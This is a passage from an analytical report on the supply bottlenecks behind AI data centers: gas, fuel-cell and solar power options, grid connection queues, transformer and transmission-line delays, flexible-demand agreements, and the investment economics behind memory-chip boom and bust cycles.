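How soon a plant can start running therefore depends heavily on its location. xAI built Colossus 2 in Memphis, a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border, and put its power plant on the Mississippi side. Mississippi let the company run trailer-mounted turbines there for up to a year without an air permit, a decision that opponents are challenging in federal court. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines.

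Project Jupiter had less success. In November 2025 its developer applied for permits for two gas plants, promising to limit each plant's operation so that its emissions stayed just under 250 tons. One plant could have emitted 521 tons without a limit, and the developer asked for a cap of 248.9. New Mexico's regulator judged that it couldn't enforce limits so close to the 250-ton threshold, so the developer lowered both to 245. The state then received more than 7,000 public comments and agreed to hold a hearing. The developer withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. In August the state's supreme court suspended the permit process for the fuel cells too, and in September it refused to let the process resume.

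Fuel cells can be approved much faster in a state with more favorable rules. Texas approved a 560 MW fuel-cell plant in 26 days, for a $900 fee. But the permit shows only that the equipment would meet a standard limit, and the developer may still have no customer, financing or gas supply.

### Gas pipelines and financing

A nearby pipeline is of little use unless the developer has a firm right to enough of its gas. The Hubbard campus in Texas has contracted 150 million cubic feet a day, enough to run about 750 MW of engines, but its permit application covers 5,230 MW. The full plant would need about seven times as much gas, so the developer either has to contract for more or does not intend to build most of the plant.

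In Texas, developers can often build a pipeline themselves. One developer in Sweetwater has budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile pipeline, which is small compared with the cost of a campus. Pipelines that need federal approval take longer. A 13-mile line for the utility plants that will supply Meta's Hyperion campus is scheduled to open in February 2028, 19 months after the application in July 2026.

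Project Jupiter's gas pipeline was due in August 2026 but still had no approved route then. The pipeline company now aims for February 2027. SemiAnalysis expects the first gas in April or May and the full 2.45 GW of generation in mid-2028. Getting the generators sooner would not bring that date forward.

Rising equipment deposits have also made it harder to break the financing deadlock between developers, lenders and customers. Some turbines on the resale market come from projects that failed after placing a firm order.

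### Running without the grid

The American grid supplies a typical site about 99.93 percent of the time. An off-grid plant needs spare generators to match this, and its engines need regular overhauls. In Caterpillar's maintenance example, an engine gets a partial overhaul after 20,000 hours, or about two and a half years of nearly continuous running.

AI training is also a difficult load to supply. Thousands of chips start and stop work together, and at Colossus 1 demand swung by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Such swings can wear out a turbine's shaft. xAI added 150 MW of Tesla batteries to smooth them. Low demand is also a problem because many turbines meet their emission limits only above about half of full output.

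Large spinning machines help keep a power system steady, and during a short circuit they produce a surge of current that trips the circuit breakers. Engines and turbines can deliver five to ten times their normal current. Batteries, solar panels and fuel cells deliver at most about twice theirs, so a site that relies on them needs additional safety equipment. SemiAnalysis estimates that the fuel cells at Project Jupiter would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, which store and release power very quickly. The largest comparable installation has 58 MW.

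Buyers are accepting more interruptions than they used to. Microsoft has left out on-site generators and uninterruptible power supplies for the GPUs at its Fairwater site in Atlanta, where the grid is reliable. This should make off-grid power easier to supply, because the last fraction of a percent of reliability is the most expensive.

### The cost of waiting for power

Solar panels with batteries don't need air permits or pipelines, but their electricity usually costs more. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, a November 2026 paper by Alex Newkirk and colleagues, examines whether faster construction makes up for the higher cost.

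The paper models a data center at each of 4,317 places across the continental United States. It calculates each site's hourly power demand over a year from measured AI training loads and local weather, which determines how much cooling the site needs. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 131 MW at peak. The paper then finds the cheapest design that can run the site at least 99 percent of the time for each of four supplies: a grid connection, an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup, and two solar and battery systems. One solar system converts its power to alternating current, the type the grid carries. The other uses direct current throughout, which saves equipment and energy and lowers the cost by an average of 18 percent, or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh).

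The usual way to compare power plants is the *levelized cost of energy* (LCOE), which divides lifetime costs by lifetime output, with both discounted to the present. Newkirk and colleagues add the value of the computing that the site loses while it waits:

adjusted LCOE = [Σ (C_cap,t + C_op,t + VLC_t) ÷ (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)] ÷ [Σ E_t ÷ (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)]

C_cap,t and C_op,t are the capital and operating costs in year t, E_t is the energy delivered, and r is the discount rate, 7 percent in the main case. The half-year in the exponent places each year's costs at its midpoint. The value of lost computing is

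VLC_t = number of GPUs × idle hours in year t × rental price per GPU-hour

Leaving 100,000 GPUs idle for a year loses about $2.1 billion in rental income at $2.40 per GPU-hour (100,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.40). The paper uses the rental price because a company that can't earn that much from its own work could rent out the chips.

Solar with batteries takes 24 months in the model, an estimate from earlier research that industry experts considered reasonable. Gas takes about four years, because the turbine takes 36 months to arrive and 30 percent of the 40-month construction schedule, or 12 months, has to wait for it. Connecting to the grid takes 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the region.

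If the cost of waiting is ignored, the grid is usually cheapest, and for large sites gas is cheaper than solar in most places. Including that cost makes direct-current solar cheapest in 85 percent of locations and the grid cheapest in the other 15 percent. Gas is cheapest almost nowhere because places with cheap gas tend to have cheap grid power too. If a gas plant takes three years instead of four, solar is still cheapest in about 55 percent of locations, gas in 35 percent and the grid in 9 percent.

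One year has such a large effect because the computing is worth far more than the electricity costs. The table applies the formula to a site that draws 100 MW on average, over 27 years.

| Time until power arrives | Cost of lost computing per kWh |
|---|---|
| 2 years | $0.43 |
| 3 years | $0.67 |
| 4 years | $0.95 |
| 5 years | $1.25 |

Solar is a better choice than a gas plant that takes four years to build unless solar electricity costs about 52 cents per kWh more. If the gas plant takes three years, that threshold falls to about 25 cents. The cost of solar power varies by about 40 cents per kWh across most locations, so in many of them the better choice switches from solar to gas when the build time falls from four years to three. The cost varies less with average sunshine than with the worst run of cloudy days, which determines how many batteries a site needs. Two sites in Colorado and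 northern California get nearly the same yearly sunshine, but solar power costs 21 cents per kWh at the first and 61 cents at the second.

### Why developers still choose gas

AI companies have mostly ordered gas equipment, which seems to contradict the 85 percent result. One reason is that the paper's gas plants use only turbines. The paper leaves piston engines and fuel cells to future research, although many developers now buy them to avoid the turbine queue. If an engine plant also takes two years, solar is no faster, and the choice depends on which source of electricity is cheaper.

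Solar also needs a lot of land. If panels produce a quarter of their rated output on average, an average load of 100 MW needs at least 400 MW of them, before allowing for losses or cloudy weather. At the paper's 4.17 acres per megawatt, that is about 1,700 acres. A site with a peak load of 1 GW would need around 20 square miles. The paper finds that the price of land hardly matters, but it assumes that developers can buy enough of it without delay.

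Experience with such systems is limited. Crusoe and Redwood Materials have run a small data center in Nevada on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries since June 2025. It was available 99.2 percent of the time over seven months, with the grid as backup. Much of the direct-current equipment in the paper's cheapest design is not yet produced at large scale.

The paper also leaves out the cost of new substations and lines, which makes grid power look cheaper than it is. It uses the queue for power plants as a stand-in for the queue that data centers face, which could bias the comparison in either direction.

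### If chips are the scarce input

The paper's value of delay depends on having chips that would otherwise be running. If a company is still waiting for its chips, early power has nothing to run. The loss that a late power supply causes is then

GPUs × 8,760 × rental price × (years until power − years until chips)

or zero if the chips arrive after the power. For 100,000 GPUs at $2.40 an hour, before discounting, the loss is as follows.

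| Chips arrive after | Lost with solar (2 years) | Lost with gas (4 years) | Advantage of solar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | $4.2 billion | $8.4 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 2 years | 0 | $4.2 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 3 years | 0 | $2.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 4 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A wait of up to two years for chips doesn't affect the comparison, because both power supplies take at least that long. A three-year wait halves the premium for the faster one, and a four-year wait removes it.

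The rental price also overstates the loss for a company that hasn't bought its chips yet, because it can delay the purchase. Dylan Patel estimates that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run. The company therefore loses only about $1.00 in profit for each GPU-hour of delay, or $0.9 billion a year for 100,000 GPUs. Newkirk and colleagues calculate that solar and the grid cost the same in the median location when a GPU-hour is worth $1.61. At $1.00, solar would cost less than the grid only in the sunniest places or those with the slowest grid connections.

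But an AI company may earn far more from its own models than the rental price of the chips. SemiAnalysis's figure of $100 billion in yearly revenue per gigawatt is about six times what the H100s in the paper would earn in rent. A company with power ready can also outbid a competitor for scarce chips. In that case, early power is still valuable to the company, but it doesn't increase total computing, because the chips would otherwise have run somewhere else.

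In one resale, a buyer paid a 46 percent premium to get a turbine about three years sooner. An entire off-grid plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity, so the premium would be at most about $2.3 billion per gigawatt even if it applied to the whole plant. A gigawatt rents for $10–13 billion a year, so the buyer paid less than three months' rent for the earlier delivery. One sale is weak evidence, but it suggests that most buyers value getting power three years earlier at less than three years of rent. Some may lack the chips to use it, and others can get engines or fuel cells instead, which limits what anyone will pay for a turbine.

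## Grid connections, transformers and transmission lines

Most American data centers still run on grid power. To get it, a developer has to wait for the utility to approve the connection, for equipment such as transformers, and sometimes for a new high-voltage line. *US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis report (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), describes a common case in which a utility agrees to supply 500 MW in 2027 but later moves the date to 2029 because it can't get transformers and circuit breakers sooner. Utilities often pay no penalty for such delays.

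| Wait | Current length | What money can shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and connection of a large load | 2–4 years in the main US markets, up to 7 in Northern Virginia | Building the upgrades, but rarely the studies |
| Large transformer | 2–4 years | The queue, if the buyer orders early |
| New high-voltage line | 4–8 years, sometimes more than 12 | Construction, but not permits or lawsuits |

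### Connecting a data center

A developer applies to the utility, stating how much power the site needs and when. Engineers add the new load to a computer model of the grid at peak demand. If a line or transformer would overload, they design an upgrade and estimate its cost. The developer then signs an agreement and pays a deposit, the utility builds any upgrade, and both sides test the connection.

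In the main American markets, a grid connection commonly takes two to four years, according to Area Development. The property firm JLL puts the average at more than four years in the largest markets worldwide, according to DCNN's *Global data centre build-out projected to require $3tn*. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* puts the wait in Northern Virginia at up to seven years. These estimates come from property specialists and analysts, and are harder to check than the project-by-project records for power plants.

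Part of the delay comes from applications for projects that nobody will build. Developers often apply at several places for one project, and engineers spend time on every application. In October 2025, data centers seeking a connection in Texas added up to 143.5 GW, while the state grid's record demand was 85.9 GW, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). Britain in 2025, and Germany and Texas in 2026, began giving priority to projects that are ready to build instead of those that applied first.

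Money helps mostly at the later steps. Paying more doesn't usually make the utility's engineers finish a study sooner, but developers can pay for upgrades, post large deposits, or promise to pay for power plants built to serve them, even if they don't use the electricity. They can also buy a site that already has a connection agreement.

### The separate queue for power plants

New power plants wait in a separate queue for grid connections, and researchers often use its delays as a proxy for those of data centers because the data are much better. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory collects the data from grid operators covering about 97 percent of American generating capacity. Its report *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025) found that the median plant completed in 2024 had taken 55 months from its first request to commercial operation, compared with 36 months in 2015 and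 22 in 2008. The 2026 edition puts the figure for 2025 at more than five years, according to the American Public Power Association. *Queues Are Healing* (Interconnection.fyi, 2026) suggests that waits have since shortened, with a median of 4.8 years in the first half of 2026 compared with 5.5 years in 2025.

Much of that time comes after the grid operator has finished its studies. Among plants completed in 2024 for which Rand and colleagues had dates, the median plant started operating 35 months after its developer signed a connection agreement, up from 19 months in 2015. Developers still had to find customers, get permits and build the plant, and some had to wait for transmission upgrades.

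The studies themselves can be fairly quick. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Chicago, studies projects in groups, in three phases. PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) gives average times of 120, 183 and 152 days for the main study in each phase, about 15 months in all. Only 130 of the group's 306 projects were left by the third phase. Withdrawals like these can force engineers to redo studies for the remaining projects, because an upgrade that one plant would have paid for may no longer go ahead. Works in Progress describes an extreme case in which a restudy raised a wind farm's upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started running.

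An agreement doesn't guarantee a power plant either. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that since 2020, developers in PJM's area have abandoned about 24 GW of projects after signing one. Permits caused schedule changes more often than supply chains did.

The generator queue is therefore a poor proxy for a data center's wait. A generator's wait includes years spent finding customers and building the power plant, which would make the estimate too long. But 55 percent of the plants used to calculate the 2024 median were in Texas, where connections are faster, so the median is too short for much of the country. The two queues also affect each other, since a utility short of generation may not approve a new data center until a new plant is running.

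### Transformers and switchgear

Besides transformers, a grid connection needs switchgear, the equipment that controls and isolates circuits. It includes circuit breakers, which cut the current when something fails.

Estimates of the wait for a large transformer run from two to four years. *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), gives two to three years, and Gallino gives two and a half. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give three to four years for the transformers that raise the voltage at power plants, compared with about 18 months in normal times. If production takes no more than 18 months, at least half of that three-to-four-year wait is queue time.

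Smaller equipment arrives sooner. JLL's average for data-center equipment is 33 weeks, half as long again as before 2020.

A transformer has a core of thin steel sheets with copper coils around it. The core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, a silicon steel whose crystals are lined up so that it loses little energy as the magnetic field reverses. Few mills make it, and the United States has only one producer, Cleveland-Cliffs. An ordinary steel mill can't switch to it quickly, because the rolling and heat treatment that line up the crystals need special equipment and close control.

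Labor also limits transformer production. Utilities order large transformers to their own specifications, so factories make them in small numbers and workers wind much of the copper by hand. A badly placed turn or damaged insulation can cause a failure years later, so new winders need long training. After winding, the factory dries the coils in an oven, fills the tank with oil and tests the finished unit at high voltage. A company short of winders or test bays can't raise output much by buying more steel.

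New transformer factories take years to open and reach full output. In September 2025, Hitachi Energy announced a large-transformer plant in Virginia that should open in 2028, and it will then need time to train workers and increase production. The IEA expects manufacturers to expand existing factories modestly and build few new ones, because they are wary of adding too much capacity. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that transformer supply tightened further over the past year.

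GE Vernova has spent $5.3 billion to take full ownership of the transformer maker Prolec GE. The change of ownership does not increase the supply of transformers, though it may well be a smart way for GE Vernova to secure a scarce input, as Gallino presents it. A data-center company can shorten its own wait by reserving factory slots before choosing a site, particularly if it orders a standard design that works in many places. This also makes other buyers wait longer, unless manufacturers expand in response to the orders.

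### New transmission lines

Some transmission lines take much longer than the IEA's range of four to eight years for a new line in an advanced economy. For example, the regional grid operator approved Cardinal-Hickory Creek, a 102-mile line between Iowa and Wisconsin, in December 2011. The companies building it spent more than six years on planning, routes and environmental studies before they applied to Wisconsin's regulator in April 2018. Wisconsin approved the line in 2019 and Iowa in May 2020, and construction began in 2021.

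Opponents then sued over a crossing of about a mile through a wildlife refuge on the Mississippi. Crews built most of the rest of the line during the case. An appeals court allowed the crossing to go ahead in May 2024, and the whole line was in service by late September, nearly 13 years after the grid operator approved it. Construction took about three and a half of those years, and crews finished the disputed crossing within about four months of getting access.

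More money might have paid for extra crews or a different route, but the project would still have needed approval from two states and several federal agencies. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect a large expansion of American transmission only in the 2030s, when big electricity users may have the credit to underwrite entire lines. That would settle the question of who pays, which often delays projects, but developers would still have to deal with landowners and courts.

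China builds transmission lines much faster. Its Changji–Guquan line carries up to 12 GW about 2,000 miles from Xinjiang to Anhui. Construction began in January 2016, and the line entered service in September 2019. It is about twenty times as long as Cardinal-Hickory Creek but took about as long to build. This construction time isn't comparable to the American line's 13 years, because it excludes earlier planning. One state-owned company plans, finances and builds most of China's long lines, and local opponents have much less power to stop them.

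### Waits in different regions

*From Grid to Chip* compares ten data-center regions, using JLL's estimates of the time from planning to grid connection.

| Region | Lead time | Running | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 10 years | 0.85 GW | 0.25 GW |
| Tokyo | 10 years | 1.2 GW | 1.7 GW |
| Frankfurt | 7 years | 0.8 GW | 1.2 GW |
| London | 7 years | 1.3 GW | 1.3 GW |
| Virginia | 7 years | 11.3 GW | 37.5 GW |
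| Atlanta | 5 years | 1.8 GW | 10 GW |
| Singapore | 4 years | 1.0 GW | 0.24 GW |
| Sydney | 3 years | 0.75 GW | 1.1 GW |
| Dallas | 2.5 years | 1.8 GW | 10 GW |
| Mumbai | 2 years | 0.75 GW | 1.0 GW |

A data center usually takes 18 to 36 months to build, so waiting for a grid connection adds little or no delay in Dallas and Mumbai but at least seven years in Amsterdam. Waits also vary within each region, which a single regional figure doesn't capture. A project next to a substation with spare capacity may connect years before one across town.

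Denmark, the Netherlands and the Canadian province of Alberta have paused new applications for grid connections. The Netherlands also gives homes, hospitals and schools priority for connections. Dublin has had an effective moratorium that lasts until 2028, according to Ember's *Grids for data centres*. Since December 2025, Ireland has required large data centers to provide generation on site or nearby. Under rules like these, paying more would not secure a quick connection. Amazon reports waits of up to seven years in Europe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's European data centers challenged by grid delays*.

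The size of the grid matters too. Data-center capacity equals about 18 percent of peak demand on the island of Ireland, 6 or 7 percent in the United States and 2 percent in China. A gigawatt campus would be a large addition to the Irish grid but negligible at the national level in China.

### Spare capacity outside peak hours

Many new data centers can use spare capacity on the existing grid instead of waiting for a new line. The amount of spare capacity depends on which hours one counts.

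Grid planners count the hours of highest demand. They calculate

headroom = dependable supply − peak demand − required reserves

Dependable supply is the output that planners can count on when the system is under most strain. CSIS applies PJM's ratings, which count 78 percent of a gas plant's rated capacity and 13 percent of a solar farm's, to the whole country. At those ratings, 10 GW of new solar adds only 1.3 GW of dependable supply. By this measure CSIS finds no spare capacity nationally, although some regions have a little. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect national headroom to turn negative by 2027. PJM is already short, as its latest auction, for 2027–2028, secured about 6.5 GW less than its reliability target.

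For most of the year, however, demand is far below the peak. Works in Progress reports that 42 percent of Texas's capacity was idle half the time in 2024. Some of that capacity may have been solar panels, which can't generate power at night. A Duke University study cited in *From Grid to Chip* gives a more useful estimate. It found that American grids could take 76 GW of new load, about a tenth of current peak demand, if the new users could go without power for the equivalent of 0.25 percent of the year.

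That is about 22 hours at full load. At the rents Patel quotes, losing 22 hours of computing costs $25–33 million per gigawatt each year. A company should accept these terms if they bring the connection forward by even a few weeks.

The Duke estimate compares supply and demand across whole regions, so it misses local lines that are already full. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect American data centers to add 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW a year by 2030. If growth is steady until then, the 76 GW in the Duke estimate would cover the data centers added in 2027 and 2028 but little more.

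### Agreements to cut demand

Data centers can cut their use of grid power by pausing work, moving it to another site, or switching to batteries and generators. Training runs save their progress regularly, so they are easier to interrupt than a service that answers users. *From Grid to Chip* cites an estimate that interruptible work is worth less than a tenth as much per unit of electricity as work that must run on demand. It also describes a test in which software cut a GPU cluster's power use on request while keeping high-priority jobs running. The cluster drew 130 kilowatts, and a gigawatt campus would draw over 7,000 times as much.

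The best evidence that such agreements save time comes from power plants. Texas lets a new plant connect before all the grid upgrades are finished, as long as it reduces output when lines are full. Rand and colleagues found that plants in Texas waited an average of 23 months for a connection agreement, compared with 35 months for a similar type of service elsewhere. Texas also differs in other ways, including its regulator, so the rule may not explain the whole 12-month difference. On other American grids, most plants choose a slower, guaranteed connection because they would otherwise lose payments for being available at peak times.

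Texas has adopted similar rules for data centers. Under one, a site with 1,000 MW of computers might agree never to draw more than 100 MW from the grid and generate the rest itself. Under another, a 150 MW site without generators might let the grid operator cut its draw to 100 MW when lines are overloaded, until new transmission makes the cuts unnecessary. The rules took effect in July 2026, so there is no record yet of how much time they save. The grid operator says the 1,000 MW arrangement doesn't speed up the connection process, though it lets more of the site start within the existing limits.

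Developers sometimes object to the terms. Crusoe has two data centers beside a Texas wind farm that produces at most 265.5 MW. Regulators required the two data centers to be able to shed 525.5 MW between them, about twice the wind farm's maximum output, over the company's objection, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*. Interconnection.fyi's *Colocation in ERCOT Evolves, Virginia Fast Track, and More* reports that the most disputed condition is that they must do so within 30 minutes in a grid emergency.

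Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis think flexible demand could free tens of gigawatts, but they doubt it will spread quickly because of commercial and regulatory obstacles. SemiAnalysis has long favored on-site power, the main alternative, but the doubt is reasonable because a cloud company may have promised its customers continuous service, and a utility can't count on a cut in demand that it can't enforce. Some data centers may have no choice, since PJM has announced that in an emergency, those without their own power supply will lose electricity before households do.

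### Choosing another site

Developers can also avoid a queue by building elsewhere. JLL's *North America Data Center Report* (2026) finds that 64 percent of the capacity under construction is in newer markets, such as West Texas, Tennessee, Wisconsin and Ohio. The Carnegie Endowment uses a financial model to compare countries and finds that getting power quickly matters more to a project's returns than cheap energy or tax breaks.

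Training can move easily, but services that need low latency or dense fiber networks have more reason to stay near existing hubs. Developers are planning more than three times Virginia's present capacity in the state despite its seven-year wait, although some of those plans are probably speculative. CSIS expects nine states to hold 70 percent of American data-center capacity by 2030.

The faster regions will also run out of spare capacity. Texas has one of the shortest waits in the comparison, but its grid operator forecasts a power shortage in the summer of 2028. A developer applying in Dallas today may therefore wait longer than two and a half years.

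## Why suppliers build too little, then too much

Makers of memory, turbines, transformers and lithography machines all had more orders in 2026 than they could fill, yet many expanded cautiously. Construction takes so long that today's price is weak evidence of what a new plant will earn. A memory fab approved in late 2026 will sell most of its output in the 2030s. If demand has fallen by then, its owner can't recover the cost by selling the fab, because few companies want to buy one in a slump.

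### The value of waiting

Suppose a fab costs $20 billion and will be worth $40 billion if demand holds or $5 billion if it collapses, with equal odds. Building now brings an average profit of $2.5 billion. If the company can wait a year to see whether demand holds, it will build only if it does, for an average profit of $10 billion. Building now is better only if waiting would reduce the profit by more than $15 billion when demand holds.

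So an expected profit isn't enough to justify building. Sødal (2001), in *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags*, describes a general rule for a plant whose value moves unpredictably, which is to build once

value ÷ cost = β ÷ (β − 1)

where β (beta) is the positive solution of

½σ²β² + (μ − ½σ²)β − ρ = 0

Here σ is the yearly volatility of the plant's value, μ its expected growth rate and ρ the discount rate. With no expected growth and a 10 percent discount rate, the company should wait until the plant is worth 1.6 times its cost at 20 percent volatility, or 2.4 times its cost at 40 percent.

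*Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1987) applies this reasoning to projects that take years. In its model, a company can spend only a limited amount each year, can pause if prospects worsen, and earns nothing until the project is complete. Under even moderate uncertainty, a company in the model invests far too much if it follows the ordinary rule of building whenever expected revenue exceeds cost.

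Being able to pause is valuable in memory, where equipment costs much more than buildings. *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks* (Castellano, 2026) reports that Samsung is spending 46 trillion won ($34 billion) on a plant at Onyang, South Korea, that will stack and package HBM. Only 6 trillion won of that is for the building. If demand weakens before the planned opening in June 2028, Samsung could probably postpone some of the other 40 trillion.

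Waiting to invest is useful only if the company learns something in the meantime. Crouzet argues that companies usually do learn by waiting to buy equipment and buildings, whose value depends on outside conditions, but not by delaying research, which they have to do to find out whether it succeeds. A memory maker can watch AI revenue without building a fab, but an AI company may have to buy the chips to learn how much a larger model earns. This could be one reason AI companies commit money sooner than their suppliers do.

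### Why a long lag can hasten investment

Waiting also has a cost that grows with the lead time. A company that hasn't started building when the price jumps will miss several years of high profits, while one that has started can limit its loss if the price falls by closing the plant when it is finished. Bar-Ilan and Strange (1996), in *Investment Lags*, concluded that with a six-year lag even moderate uncertainty could make a company invest sooner than it would under certainty.

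Sødal found that they had confused yearly volatility with the spread of possible prices at the end of the lag in their calculations. The table gives the corrected prices at which a company should start building. The plant in this example costs as much to build as to run for a year, and it breaks even at a price of 1.025.

| Yearly volatility of the price | Starting price, no lag | Starting price, six-year lag |
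|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.025 | 1.025 |
| 10% | 1.243 | 1.146 |
| 20% | 1.405 | 1.145 |
| 45% | 1.791 | 1.072 |
| 71% | 2.221 | 1.031 |
| 100% | 2.753 | 1.078 |

At 20 percent volatility, a company that can build instantly should wait until the price is 37 percent above break-even, but one with a six-year lag should wait only until it is 12 percent above. The lag removes much of the reason to wait, but it doesn't make the company start below break-even, as the original figures implied it would. At about 13 percent volatility, starting below break-even would take a lag of more than 12 years, and even longer if the plant costs more to build. A fab costs far more to build than to run for a year, so the lag should have a weaker effect on decisions to build fabs.

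*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) studies a company like an electric utility. When a plant takes one year to build, uncertainty makes the utility wait longer and then build a larger plant. When it takes eight years, uncertainty hardly matters, and can even make the utility build slightly earlier and smaller. But the utility has to meet demand and bears a cost for every shortage. A memory maker earns more during a shortage, so it has much less reason to build early as insurance.

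*The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* found that American manufacturers invested less when uncertainty was higher. Many manufacturers can expand much faster than a chipmaker, so this is weak evidence about projects with the longest lags. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) uses a simplified version of the Bar-Ilan and Strange model. It finds that uncertainty reduces investment when lags are short, but some uncertainty can increase it when lags are long. Competition also pushes companies to start earlier, since one that waits may lose its customers to a rival.

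### The cobweb model

Caution can explain a shortage early in a boom, but not why suppliers later build too much. One explanation is the *cobweb model*, which economists in Italy, the Netherlands and the United States worked out independently around 1930. Ezekiel (1938) brought the theory together in *The Cobweb Theorem*. In the model, producers plan their output based on today's price, but that output arrives later, at the same time as everyone else's. The name comes from the pattern this makes on a graph of supply and demand.

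Suppose memory makers sell 100 units a year at a price of 100. An AI boom then raises demand, so that selling Q units now brings a price of

P = 400 − 2Q

Producers need three years to change their output, and they plan to make 60 + 0.4P units, where P is the price when they decide.

| Years after the boom begins | Output per year | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 100 | 200 |
| 3–5 | 140 | 120 |
| 6–8 | 108 | 184 |
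| 9–11 | 134 | 133 |
| 12–14 | 113 | 174 |

The price doubles at once because no producer can make more yet. Each producer's expansion would be profitable at a price of 200, but the combined expansions push the price down to 120. Producers then cut back too far, which causes another shortage. A full cycle lasts six years, twice the three-year lag.

Each swing is 0.8 times as large as the one before, so output converges to 122 and price to 156. The ratio of 0.8 is the effect of output on price (2) multiplied by the effect of price on planned output (0.4). If the ratio were 1, the swings would stay the same size, and if it were above 1, they would grow.

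The model was designed with farming in mind, but fabs last much longer than crops. A farmer can plant less next season, while a memory maker will usually keep operating a finished fab as long as the price covers its running costs. Output in year six would then stay near 140 instead of falling to 108, and the glut would last until demand caught up. The price would return to 156 once demand had grown about 15 percent from its level after the boom began. That would take nine months if demand grew 20 percent a year, but almost three years at 5 percent. A temporary excess of memory would therefore do little harm while AI demand was still growing quickly.

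A weakness of the model is that producers never learn. The economist John Muth objected in 1961 that producers would use all the information they had, as the firms in Kydland and Prescott's model do. In the example, producers who allowed for each other's plans would expect a price of 156 and build just enough to supply 122 units. Real cycles could come from repeated forecasting mistakes or from a series of events that producers could not have predicted, and economists have not settled which matters more. Ezekiel cautioned that the cobweb model does not explain every commodity cycle.

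### How orders exaggerate demand

Even a supplier with a good forecasting method may have poor data, because it sees its customers' orders instead of final sales. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) showed that orders can vary more than sales even when every buyer behaves sensibly, and that longer lead times increase the difference.

Suppose a server maker uses 100 units of memory a month and keeps enough in stock or on order to cover the lead time. Its use then rises to 110, and it expects the increase to last. With a three-month lead time, it wants to have 330 units in stock or on order instead of 300, so it orders 110 + 30 = 140 that month. With a nine-month lead time, about what Hewlett Packard Enterprise reported for memory in late 2026, it orders 110 + 90 = 200, so a 10 percent rise in use doubles its order. If its use then falls back to 100,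 it needs 90 fewer units in stock or on order, so it orders only 100 − 90 = 10.

Shortages add a second distortion. If a supplier fills half of every order, as Micron roughly does, a customer that needs 100 units has a reason to ask for 200. Record prices show that the shortage is real, so customers can't all have doubled their orders. But if they had inflated their orders by a third, actual need would be 1.5 times supply instead of twice. Customers would drop the extra orders once deliveries improved, possibly just as the fabs built to fill them opened. Lee and colleagues also found that buyers distort orders by batching them and by buying early when they expect prices to rise.

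### Booms and busts in memory

The memory industry has gone through this kind of cycle many times.

| Peak of the boom | What followed |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Prices collapsed in 1985, and Intel stopped making DRAM |
| 1995 | DRAM revenue fell by about 40 percent in 1996 |
| 2000 | DRAM revenue fell by about 60 percent in 2001 |
| 2006 | Prices fell below cost, and Germany's Qimonda filed for insolvency in 2009 |
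| 2010 | Japan's Elpida filed for bankruptcy protection in 2012, and Micron later bought it |
| 2018 | DRAM revenue fell by more than a third in 2019 |
| 2021 | SK hynix lost 7.7 trillion won from operations in 2023 |

These peaks were six years apart on average, as the cobweb model predicts for a three-year lag. This is weaker support for the model than it seems, because the gaps ranged from three to eleven years and the table omits a milder downturn in 2015–16. Several busts also coincided with falls in demand after the dot-com boom, during the 2008 financial crisis and at the end of the pandemic surge in PC sales. Overbuilding made those busts worse but was not their only cause.

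The bankruptcies left three companies, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, with most of the market. Each therefore has more reason to consider how its own new fabs will affect the price, but this didn't prevent the slump of 2022–23. During and soon after the slump, SK hynix paused M15X and Samsung paused its Pyeongtaek line, and these pauses contributed to the present shortage.

### A shortage until 2030 or a glut by 2028

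In October 2026, SK hynix warned that the memory shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). In June, Micron had said only that it would outlast 2027 (Li, 2026, *Micron says AI memory shortage will outlast 2027*). But by July a rally in memory shares had stalled because investors feared that AI spending would eventually lead to oversupply (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*). Castellano sees the risk of oversupply in 2028 and 2029, when all three big manufacturers will have new capacity.

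| Forecast | What it requires | Forecaster's interest |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix: shortage could last through 2030 | New fabs stay behind AI demand | Sells memory and benefits when customers sign long contracts |
| Micron: tight supply beyond 2027 | Strong AI demand and slow construction | Same as SK hynix |
| Worried investors: possible glut by 2028 | New fabs open as AI spending slows | Can profit from a rise or fall in memory shares, depending on what they own |
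| Castellano: risk of a glut in 2028–29 | HBM demand grows more slowly | Writes for investors and favors equipment makers, which earn money while fabs are under construction |

SK hynix had another reason to sound confident, since its shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak. The Bank of Korea, which has less to gain from either outcome, estimated that South Korean exports could fall as much as $100 billion short of earlier forecasts if American technology companies cut their infrastructure spending. The bank considers this a possible risk rather than the outcome it expects.

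A rough calculation helps compare the forecasts. If supply grows by a factor F each year and need by a factor G, supply catches up after

ln(need ÷ supply today) ÷ ln(F ÷ G) years

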